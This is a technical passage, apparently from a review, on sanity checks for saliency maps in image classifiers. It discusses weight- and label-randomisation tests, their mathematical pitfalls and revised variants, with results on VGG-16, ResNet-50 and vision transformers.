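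There are enough photographs to make the difference between SqueezeNet and MobileNet-V2 reliable for these two trained networks, but each architecture was trained only once, so the difference may not hold for the architectures in general. Accuracy could also explain the difference. SqueezeNet is only about as accurate as AlexNet, which is about 20 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the saliency maps of a network that misclassifies more photographs may well highlight different regions.

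The second row is more informative because it compares each network with a slightly altered copy of itself. Rounding barely changed the maps of SqueezeNet and VGG-16 but greatly changed those of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are the only two of the six networks without skip connections. That might be the reason, but the six differ in too many other ways to establish it. One could test this by training SqueezeNet several times with and without skip connections. Its designers described a version with them in 2016.

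## What do maps from networks with random weights show?

Comparing architectures using random weights removes the effects of training, and drawing new weights takes seconds. But researchers have mostly used networks with random weights to check whether a saliency method responds to what a network has learned. Only a few results compare untrained networks of different architectures.

### The weight-randomisation test

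Adebayo and colleagues designed the weight-randomisation test to check whether saliency maps depend on a network's learned weights. The test compares a trained network's map for an image and a class with the map produced after some or all of the weights are replaced with random numbers, then averages the similarity over many images. A network with random weights can't classify anything, so if its maps still look like the trained network's, the maps are a poor guide to what the trained network learned. Later work disputes how far this reasoning holds.

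In a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is sensitive to the weights because it equals (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the map.

The test has three forms, which differ in the layers that receive random weights. Number the layers from 1, nearest the image, to L, the output layer. Let θ stand for trained weights and θ̃ for random ones:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{all at once:}\quad & (\tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_L)\\
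\text{cascading, step } k:\quad & (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{L-k},\ \tilde\theta_{L-k+1}, \dots, \tilde\theta_L)\\
\text{one layer, } l:\quad & (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{l-1},\ \tilde\theta_l,\ \theta_{l+1}, \dots, \theta_L)
\end{aligned}$$

The cascade randomises the network layer by layer, from the output layer down towards the image, and each randomised layer stays random. The last step leaves the whole network random, and the earlier steps show how deep the randomisation must go before the map changes. Randomising a single layer, with all the others left as trained, shows how much the map depends on that layer alone. Full randomisation is the most useful for questions about architecture, because single-layer randomisation and the earlier steps of the cascade leave some trained weights in place.

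### Choices that affect the result

A comparison of maps from random VGGs and random ResNets depends partly on how the weights are drawn. Adebayo and colleagues used a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform one. In a plain chain of ReLU layers without biases (constants added to each unit's sum) or normalisation, the scale of the weights doesn't affect the rank correlation between maps. Doubling one layer's weights doubles the logits and all their gradients, so the order of the pixels stays the same. In a ResNet the scale does matter, because it determines how large each block's output F(x) is relative to the input x that the skip connection adds to it.

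For each feature map, batch normalisation stores a mean m and a standard deviation s from training, along with a learned scale γ and shift β, and it turns a value z into γ(z − m)/s + β. Adebayo and colleagues randomised these values together with the weights. Keeping the pretrained values would leave part of the training in the supposedly random network. The stored m and s would also no longer match the network's activations, because they describe those that the old weights produced.

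The number of sets of random weights tested also matters, because each set gives the network quirks that testing on more photographs doesn't average out. Adebayo and colleagues do not report how many sets they drew.

The maps from the trained and random networks should explain the same class, because the random network's top class is arbitrary and will usually differ from the trained network's. Once all the weights are random, the choice of class hardly matters, because the output weights for every class come from the same distribution.

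One can also compare either the signed scores or their absolute values, and for some methods this decides the outcome.

### Results on Inception v3 and two small networks

In their main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a pretrained Inception v3 in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They also tested two small networks trained on pictures of clothing and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One had two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and the other had only fully connected layers.

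Input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so both methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed on any network, however many layers were random, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which includes guided backpropagation. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from a copy with fully random weights were almost impossible to tell apart, so a doctor could not tell from the second map that its network had learned nothing.

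Grad-CAM did not clearly pass the randomization test. On Inception v3, its maps kept some of the highest SSIM values of any method during the cascade, close to those of guided backpropagation. This may only be because Grad-CAM's enlarged maps are smooth.

### Why gradient times input kept its appearance

In the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

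Both methods multiply by the image, and the image doesn't change when the weights do. Suppose that 80 per cent of an image's pixels are 0, like the black background of a digit, and the rest are 1. Let u and v be the gradients of two unrelated networks, made up of independent random numbers that are as often negative as positive. The two maps are then

$$M_i = x_i u_i, \qquad M'_i = x_i v_i$$

Both maps give every black pixel a score of exactly zero. When pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, all the white pixels therefore rank above all the black ones in both maps. The rank correlation is 0.98 (with tied pixels sharing their average rank), even though the gradients are unrelated. The rank correlation of the signed scores is 0, because a white pixel with a high score in one map is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score in the other.

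In a similar check, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real images by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially in images with many zeros. The effect is weaker in photographs, where few values are exactly zero, but large input values still tend to produce large scores. Two architectures can therefore have similar gradient-times-input maps simply because both gradients are multiplied by the same photograph.

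### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation never multiplies by the image, yet its maps resemble the image even more closely. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, and drew all its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

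Let y_j be the patch of the image under the window at position j, and w_i the i-th of N filters. V_ij is the weight that connects filter i at position j to the logit of the chosen class. The logit is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

A filter contributes to the gradient at position j only if it responds to the patch there, which means that w_i · y_j is positive. Its contribution is then V_ij w_i. Guided backpropagation also drops the contribution if V_ij is negative:

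$$g_j^{\text{grad}} = \sum_i V_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}_{w_i\cdot y_j>0}\,w_i, \qquad g_j^{\text{guided}} = \sum_i \max(V_{ij},0)\,\mathbf{1}_{w_i\cdot y_j>0}\,w_i$$

The whole map is the sum of these contributions, each placed at its own position in the image.

About half of all random filters respond to any given patch. The ones that respond have something in common, which is that they lean towards the patch:

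$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{w_i\cdot y_j>0}\,w_i\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

Guided backpropagation adds these filters with positive weights only. If there are enough filters, their random parts cancel out and the patch remains. In the ordinary gradient, V_ij is negative as often as positive, so the patch cancels out too, leaving only noise.

Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original image, whatever the class. The match isn't exact because dividing by ‖y_j‖ makes patches with small values as strong as patches with large ones. Nie and colleagues recover the image itself only by assuming that all patches have about the same norm and by ignoring the border, where fewer windows cover each pixel.

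The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. For an average error of ε, it is roughly p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. In a fully connected layer, each unit's "patch" is the whole image, which is 150,528 values for a 224×224 colour photograph.

Nie and colleagues tested this prediction on a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat with 256 random filters of 7×7 pixels, but noise with 4,096 fully connected units. When they shrank the photograph to 64×64 pixels, even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters. The reconstruction therefore depends on both the altered ReLU rule and the local connections of a convolutional network.

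Depth should make little difference, because the signals propagated back to the first layer of a deep random network also behave like normal random numbers with mean zero. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation did reproduce the photograph in fine detail.

In a trained VGG-16, the map still resembles the photograph but lacks much of the background. Trained filters respond to fewer kinds of patch than random ones (those in the first layer respond mainly to edges), and a patch that no filter responds to disappears from the map. To see which layers cause this, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background, while training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer of a trained network, the map became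 blurry. So guided backpropagation depends somewhat on the weights, and more visibly here than in the Inception v3 results.

### Full randomisation of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the test for two of the convolutional families and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them through attention layers. It compares each pretrained network's maps for 565 ImageNet photographs with those of a fully randomised copy. A similarity value near zero means that the map changed almost completely.

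The table below gives some of the results. LRP-ε is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer. In a ReLU network without biases, it is equivalent to gradient times input. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM. A dash means that the method wasn't applied to the transformer.

| | VGG-16, absolute rank correlation | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, absolute rank correlation | ResNet-50, HOG | ViT-B/16, absolute rank correlation | ViT-B/16, HOG |
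|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 | – | – |
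| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.266 | 0.145 | – | – |

The differences between methods mostly agree with what Adebayo and colleagues found. Grad-CAM stays close to zero, and so does the input gradient on VGG-16 and the transformer. Integrated gradients and LRP-ε keep some of their structure on all three networks, as expected of methods that multiply by the image.

The differences between architectures are harder to interpret because the experiment did not fully randomise every network. The input gradient keeps a correlation of 0.148 on ResNet-50 but only 0.013 on VGG-16. Only the convolutional and fully connected layers were randomised, so ResNet-50 kept its pretrained normalisation values, while VGG-16, which has no normalisation layers, became completely random. The gap could therefore come from those learned values rather than from ResNet's design. However, the transformer also kept its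 normalisation values and parts of its attention layers, and its input gradient still scored about zero.

The randomised ResNet-50 also barely responded to its input. The paper also tested LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide parts of the photograph and record how the output changes. Their maps for this network were completely flat, because hiding parts of the photograph no longer affected the output. The cause may be the normalisation layers' stored means and standard deviations, which no longer fitted the new activations. The values in the ResNet-50 columns come from this unresponsive network, and a ResNet-50 with freshly initialised normalisation layers could give quite different ones.

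The average of −0.502 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 stands out. If the random network's maps were unrelated to the trained network's, the average over 565 photographs should be close to zero. A strongly negative average means the two networks tend to highlight opposite parts of the image, as might happen if one favoured the middle and the other the border. This could be a property of ResNet-50 or a quirk of the one random copy that the paper seems to have used for each architecture.

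The trained networks also differ in their training recipes. The pretrained ResNet-50 was trained with a newer recipe than the VGG-16, and Jiang and colleagues found that the recipe can affect maps more than the choice between these two architectures.

### Comparing random networks with each other

Each value in the table compares a trained network with a random copy of the same architecture. These values measure how much a method depends on the weights, but they can't show whether random VGGs and random ResNets have different maps. If a method scored zero on both architectures, the random VGG's maps might be fine speckle and the random ResNet's a coarse grid, or both might be the same kind of speckle. If a method scored 0.3 on both, the reason might be that both random networks trace the outlines in the photograph, which would make their maps similar.

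To find an architecture effect, one has to compare random networks of several architectures directly. For one photograph, let R_A and R′_A be the maps from two random draws of architecture A, and R_B and R′_B the maps from two draws of architecture B. If sim is a similarity measure and 𝔼 the average over draws, then

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{sim}(R_A, R'_A) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{sim}(R_B, R'_B)\Big) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{sim}(R_A, R_B)$$

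is positive when random networks of the same architecture resemble each other more than random networks of different architectures do. No trained network enters the formula.

For input gradients, Δ could be close to zero even if the architecture matters. If each draw of random weights gives a new noise pattern, the maps of two random VGGs will match no better, pixel by pixel, than those of a VGG and a ResNet, even if one architecture's noise is consistently coarser. To detect this difference, one would measure the coarseness of each map and compare the two architectures' averages over many draws.

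*Playing the Network Backward* compares random networks with each other, using 500 pairs of independently randomised copies of each architecture. But it measures how differently relevance propagates backward through the layers of the two copies, and doesn't compare their maps. The measure also requires both networks to have the same layers, so it can't compare a VGG with a ResNet.

Nie and colleagues found a clear effect of architecture. With guided backpropagation, a convolutional network's map reproduces the cat in the input image, while a fully connected network's map is noise. Their theory predicts this difference for almost any random draw of the weights.

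The evidence for differences between convolutional architectures is much more limited. Nie and colleagues also computed maps for ResNet-50 and noticed grid-like textures that were missing from the VGG-16 maps. They suspected that skip connections caused the textures but did not test this. ResNet-50 also has stride-2 convolutions, which VGG-16 lacks and which could produce a grid too. They judged the maps by eye, on very few images. Still, the textures appeared with both random and trained weights, so they may be an effect of architecture that persists after training.

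### Untrained networks can already favour the object

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) makes a more precise comparison by measuring how strongly the input gradient favours the object. It compares two versions of a small network with two convolutional layers for classifying MNIST digits. One version is plain, and the other adds a fixed rule, called lateral inhibition, that adjusts each unit's output according to the average input around it. The rule has no weights to train, so both versions have the same number of weights.

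Their score compares the average size of the gradient per pixel on and off the digit:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean } |\partial S_c/\partial x| \text{ on the digit}}{\text{mean } |\partial S_c/\partial x| \text{ off the digit}}$$

A score of 0 means that the gradient is equally strong on and off the digit, and a score of 1 means that it is ten times as strong on the digit as off it. The digit includes a one-pixel margin around the strokes.

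| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | +1.09 (about 12 times) | +0.47 (about 3 times) |
| With lateral inhibition | +0.89 (about 8 times) | +1.13 (about 13 times) |

The untrained plain network had a gradient about 12 times as strong on the digit as off it. A map that concentrates on the object is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to use the object. Studies that rate architectures by how well their maps locate objects, such as the one by Nourelahi and colleagues, would need untrained networks' scores as a baseline.

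Training reduced the plain network's preference for the digit, and a separate test suggests that this change reflects what the network had learned. The trained plain network's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent when Cohen and Gilmore replaced the digit's pixels with noise, and to 67.0 per cent when they replaced the same number of background pixels.

Before training, the plain network favoured the digit more strongly than the network with lateral inhibition, but training reversed this order. Comparing only untrained networks would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about the trained ones. The trained network with lateral inhibition scored +1.13 with a simplified gradient that treats part of the rule as constant. The exact gradient gives +0.95, still well above the plain network's +0.47.

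This preference for the digit does not necessarily contradict the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the input gradient of a random network is noise, because noise can be stronger in one part of the image than in another. The theory also assumes ReLU units, whereas these networks use tanh, a smooth activation function that is steep near zero and flat further out. How much gradient a tanh unit passes back therefore depends on its input, so the size of the gradient can follow the image even when its signs are random.

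The result may not hold for photographs. In an MNIST image, the digit is the only thing on a black background, so the score can't distinguish maps that highlight objects from maps that highlight any region that isn't uniform. Most photographs also have texture in the background, so an untrained network's maps might not highlight the object any more than the background.

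## When does the weight-randomisation test mislead?

A saliency method can pass the weight-randomisation test only because its maps are noisy. A method that depends on the weights can also fail, because the image, the task or the layers that keep their trained weights make the maps before and after randomisation alike. The second error matters more here, because readers may wrongly conclude from a failed test that the map comes from the architecture.

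### Shared black pixels and lost signs

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew roughly that conclusion in an early version of their work, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. They conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly shapes those features.

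In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) offered a simpler explanation for the integrated gradients result on MNIST. The black pixels score zero in both maps, which pushes the absolute rank correlation close to 1. Even when only half the pixels are shared zeros, two otherwise unrelated maps have a correlation above 0.8.

Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlations for 50 images. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero as the network became random. With absolute scores on the non-black pixels only, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying by the image explains the remaining correlation, since images multiplied by unrelated random vectors gave an average of 0.424. Two maps that share only the image therefore score about 0.4 on this measure.

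The usual way of displaying saliency maps also hides some of the change, because it drops the signs and stretches every map to the full brightness range. When the signs were kept, parts of a digit 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random, and whole strokes broke into fragments. The stretching hides that a random network's scores add up to almost zero.

Sundararajan and Taly's note covers one method and one dataset, and they did not claim it showed that integrated gradients is trustworthy. They also accepted that people look at the pictures, not the numbers. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues later confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that multiplying by the input makes maps similar whatever the weights. They also found that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text.

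### Noisy maps pass easily

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that scored highest on each saliency map and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) found the important regions much better than the input gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Yet in the weight-randomisation test, the three gradient methods did better than guided backpropagation.

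Part of the reason is the similarity measure. The numerator of SSIM contains the covariance σ_AB of the two maps. If the covariance can't be negative and the means are fixed, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when σ_AB = 0, and it is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Pure noise has zero covariance with everything, so a method that outputs random numbers would get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between rescaled maps in the appendix to the 2022 preprint of the paper. For maps that average zero, the largest squared difference under the same condition is 2, and the input gradient and integrated gradients came close to that value.

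A small calculation shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that each map consists of a pattern plus independent noise, that the trained and random networks' patterns have a correlation of r, and that the noise has q times the variance of the pattern. The correlation between the maps is then

$$\rho = \frac{r}{1+q}$$

If r = 0.6, a noise-free method scores 0.6 and appears to ignore the weights. A method with three times as much noise as pattern scores 0.15 and appears to pass, although its pattern is just as insensitive to the weights.

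The input gradient does well on the weight-randomisation test, but its maps also differ greatly between trained networks. The ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured imply an expected cosine similarity of only about 0.16 to 0.26 between the input-gradient maps of two trained networks of the same architecture. Most of the fall in similarity from 1 towards 0 would therefore occur even if the second network were fully trained instead of random. A fairer test would measure how similar a trained network's maps are to those of random networks and to those from other training runs, then compare the two similarities.

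This "noise" is a real property of the network. The input gradient is an exact derivative, so if it changes when the weights change, it depends on them. But the test is supposed to show dependence on what the network has learned, and a gradient that differs as much between two equally good networks as it does after randomisation is weak evidence of that.

The evidence from blurring is also weak in one respect, because a method could score well without using much information about the particular network. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation tends to redraw the photograph, and blurring sharp outlines might lower any network's confidence. Binder and colleagues themselves call blurring an imperfect criterion because it produces unnatural images.

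Smooth maps without negative scores have the opposite problem. They can look alike by some measures even when they highlight different places. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports an example from a vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, its built-in maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, but the overlap of their top 10 per cent of regions was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The rank correlation was negative. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which compares masks for 100 ImageNet photographs, the cosine similarity after randomisation was 0.357 and the Pearson correlation 0.278, but the overlap of the selected regions was 0.042. If a study reports only one measure, its verdict can therefore depend on the choice of measure.

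### Randomising from the top leaves much in place

The early steps of the cascade leave the layers nearest the image as trained. Binder and colleagues write the partly random network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x), \tilde\theta)$$

where φ is the trained lower part and g the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. An accurate map should therefore give that pixel a score of about zero both before and after randomisation. The maps will agree about such pixels, and a method can only avoid this by giving them scores they don't deserve.

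Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of a VGG-16 up to layer 12 and drew five sets of random weights for the rest. The LRP maps still marked a golf ball, its flagstick and the outline of a fish. Uniform areas such as grass and the surface of a lake still scored low. Summing the activations at layer 12 and tracing them back to the image gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the trained layers had already determined much of the map.

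Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Take one unit with random, normally distributed weights, and divide its inputs into a large group L and a small group S, where every activation in L is at least K times any activation in S. If the total contribution of L is positive, the chance that the total contribution of S exceeds it is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

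where |L| and |S| are the numbers of activations in each group. If L is the strongest 10 per cent, S the weakest 50 per cent and K = 5, the chance is about 13 per cent. Using activations from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, Binder and colleagues found that these probabilities were generally low. In some ResNet-50 layers they were almost zero, because at least half the activations there were practically zero. The proof covers only a single unit, however. For a whole network, the evidence is that the maps look as the proof would predict.

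Binder and colleagues suggested randomising from the bottom instead, which destroys the strong activations first. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. With either order, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer. But the SSIM of the maps usually fell faster from the bottom up, and the differences between methods were smaller. Guided backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top, but its maps changed visibly when randomisation began at the bottom. So a network whose accuracy has fallen to chance may still contain most of the trained features that shape its maps.

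The ranking of methods changed only slightly with the order in which layers were randomised, perhaps because SSIM still gave better scores to the noisy methods. The order no longer matters once every layer is random, which is a good reason to use full randomisation when comparing architectures.

### Skip connections protect part of the map

Partial randomisation is especially misleading for networks with skip connections. If δ is the gradient that arrives at a residual block's output x + F(x) and J the matrix of derivatives of F, the gradient that leaves the block, ignoring the ReLU after the addition, is

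$$\delta_{\text{out}} = \delta + J^{\top}\delta$$

The gradient through a residual block is the sum of an identity term, from the skip connection, and J, the Jacobian of the block's convolutional branch. Randomising the block's weights changes J but leaves the identity term intact. A plain chain like VGG has no identity term, so no part of the gradient bypasses a randomised layer.

When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with their original values, and the LRP map hardly changed. The part of the map that had passed through the randomised weights changed a great deal, but it was weaker than the part that had passed through the skip connection. The network was still computing much the same function, so an accurate map should have stayed much the same.

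This argument applies most directly when the layers above the random one keep their trained weights. In the cascade, the output layer is random from the first step, so the gradient δ that enters the skip connections is random too. Trained features from lower layers still reach the output layer through the skip connections, and their locations can shape the map, but the original evidence for the class is gone. The protection is also incomplete because, in the usual ResNets, a skip connection that changes the size of the feature maps contains a 1×1 convolution, which the test also randomises.

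DenseNet's concatenation preserves most trained features when a single layer is randomised. Randomising the last convolution of DenseNet-201 directly changes less than 2 per cent of the classifier's input, whereas in VGG it changes all of it. So if a DenseNet's map changes less than a VGG's when one layer is randomised, the saliency method may still be equally sensitive to the weights of both.

The test can mislead when a study randomises the same number of layers in every network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers in each network and compares the maps for 32 images. Ten layers are more than half of a ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of a ResNet-101. The result also depends on which layers are randomised. In a test from *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), shuffling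 only the first layer's weights gave a map with a rank correlation of 0.11 with the original, while shuffling only the fourth layer's weights gave 0.92.

### Images with only one place to look

Saliency maps can correctly remain similar even after full randomisation. On MNIST, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network can also respond most strongly to it, as Cohen and Gilmore's plain network did. If both maps mark the digit, both may be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ImageNet poses a similar problem because many of its photographs show one centred object.

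They describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of one thing on another. The task T determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. To isolate the effect of training on the map, they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x, M_t is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network. The original test uses only natural tasks, such as recognising the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones, for which they knew what a correct map should show.

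In one experiment, the bottom half of the digit was deleted in half the images, and a network was trained to detect the deletion. Its guided backpropagation maps for intact digits clearly differed from those of a network with random weights. In another experiment, a rectangle, a circle or nothing was added to each digit. One network was trained to recognise the digit and another the added shape. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy, and each network's maps marked the object it was trained to recognise.

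They also tested ResNet-18 on pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon. One picture in each pair came from a fixed group of five classes, and its class was always the correct label, so the network had to learn to ignore the other picture. It was about 77 per cent accurate. Its maps marked only the espresso, while those of a ResNet-18 with random weights and of one trained normally on ImageNet marked both pictures. Both the input gradient and guided backpropagation gave this result.

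These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on what a network has learned, but they don't show that the method is safe to rely on. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye. Even if the maps can reveal training on some tasks, that doesn't help a doctor whose task is one where they can't, as with the bone-age X-rays in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

Images with several objects would also be better for comparing architectures. If a photograph has only one informative region, a VGG and a ResNet may both highlight it even if they have little else in common. If there are two objects and the label depends on only one, it is easier to distinguish a map that reflects the training from one that reflects the architecture or the image.

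### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues call the test MPRT, for Model Parameter Randomisation Test, and proposed two revised versions. Smooth MPRT reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It adds random noise η_i to the image N times, averages the maps of each network and only then compares them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\mathrm{sim}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(f,x+\eta_i),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(\tilde f,x+\eta_i)\right)$$

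E(f, x) is the trained network's saliency map, and E(f̃, x) is the randomised network's. Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50 because larger values changed the results little.

As expected, averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods most and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So either noise explains only a small part of the gap, or averaging over 50 copies doesn't remove most of the noise. Averaging also turns an input-gradient map into a SmoothGrad map, so the test no longer evaluates quite the method that people use.

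Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity ξ of each map and calculates the relative increase after full randomisation:

$$q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{\xi(\tilde e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b$$

e is the trained network's map and ẽ is the random network's. To compute ξ, one sorts a map's scores into B = 100 bins, where p_b is the share in bin b. A positive result counts as a pass, on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered map.

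Guided backpropagation ranked above the input gradient by this measure, reversing the original result. No method was consistently best across VGG-16, ResNet-18 and LeNet, a small early convolutional network. Maps of random numbers, included as a control, ranked lower than they did under the original test, but still above some real methods.

Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results under slight disturbances of the images or weights, and different results under severe ones. The table shows their scores averaged over four groups of saliency methods.

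| Network and data | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.572 | 0.592 | 0.675 |
| LeNet, FashionMNIST | 0.628 | 0.637 | 0.661 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.602 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.640 |

Efficient MPRT was clearly more reliable on LeNet with MNIST. On the two larger networks, the averages differed by less than 0.02, while the individual scores mostly had standard deviations of around 0.05. For ResNet-18, there is no real evidence that either revision helps.

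A more basic limitation of Efficient MPRT for questions about architecture is that ξ ignores where the scores are in a map. Shuffling all the pixels leaves the map's complexity unchanged. If randomisation moved the high scores from the dog to the background, the test result could therefore be zero, meaning no change. If randomisation makes a map completely flat, its complexity is zero and the result is −1, the worst possible. The LIME maps for the randomised ResNet-50 in *Playing the Network Backward* were flat, so they would fail this test even though randomisation had removed everything they showed before.

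Researchers still use the test and its variants. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a measure of fidelity to the network, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies Efficient MPRT to satellite and aerial images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues would use the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods.

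*Playing the Network Backward* also compares backward propagation in the cascade, using a distance between two networks' weighted paths from output to image. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps stayed similar, so the weights can change how a method arrives at a map without changing the map much.

### What a pass or a fail implies about the architecture

A saliency method passes the test if replacing the trained weights with random ones changes its maps by the chosen measure, but a pass doesn't rule out an effect of architecture. Maps from trained and random ResNets could share a grid pattern or a characteristic coarseness and still differ pixel by pixel. Whether a method passes can also depend on a detail of how it computes the map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input and LRP pass by taking the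 gradients of all the logits into account and setting some pixels to zero, without changing the networks' architecture.

A map that fails the test is poor evidence of what the network has learned, at least for that kind of image. If some layers kept their trained weights, the failure is not evidence about the architecture. If all the weights were randomised, the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation could come from the architecture, the image, the task or the similarity measure.

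To separate these, one can compare trained networks with random networks of another architecture as well as their own. Let T_A and R_A be the maps of a trained and a random network of architecture A, and T_B and R_B those of architecture B, all for the same image and class. The quantity to estimate, averaged over many training runs and random draws, is

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{sim}(T_A,R_A)+\mathrm{sim}(T_B,R_B)\big]-\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{sim}(T_A,R_B)+\mathrm{sim}(T_B,R_A)\big]$$

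If a trained VGG's map resembles a random ResNet's about as much as a random VGG's, and a trained ResNet's map also resembles both about equally, a failed weight-randomisation test is no evidence of an architecture effect. If trained networks' maps clearly resemble random maps from their own architecture more than those from the other, that would mean something specific to each architecture survives training. The maps need a common resolution before the comparison, because a difference in grid size could produce the same result.

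## What does training on shuffled labels add?

The weight-randomisation test removes everything a network has learned, so it can't distinguish between what the network learned from the labels and what it picked up by training on the images. The label-randomisation test keeps the training and breaks only the link between images and labels. That would make it useful for studying architecture, but researchers have mostly used it to judge saliency methods, often on very small networks.

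### The test step by step

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test alongside the weight-randomisation test. It has four steps:

1. Shuffle the training labels among the training images.
2. Train a network on the shuffled labels until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues required a training accuracy above 95 per cent.
3. Check that its accuracy on test images is no better than guessing.
4. Compute maps for the same test images from this network and from one of the same architecture trained on the true labels, then compare them.

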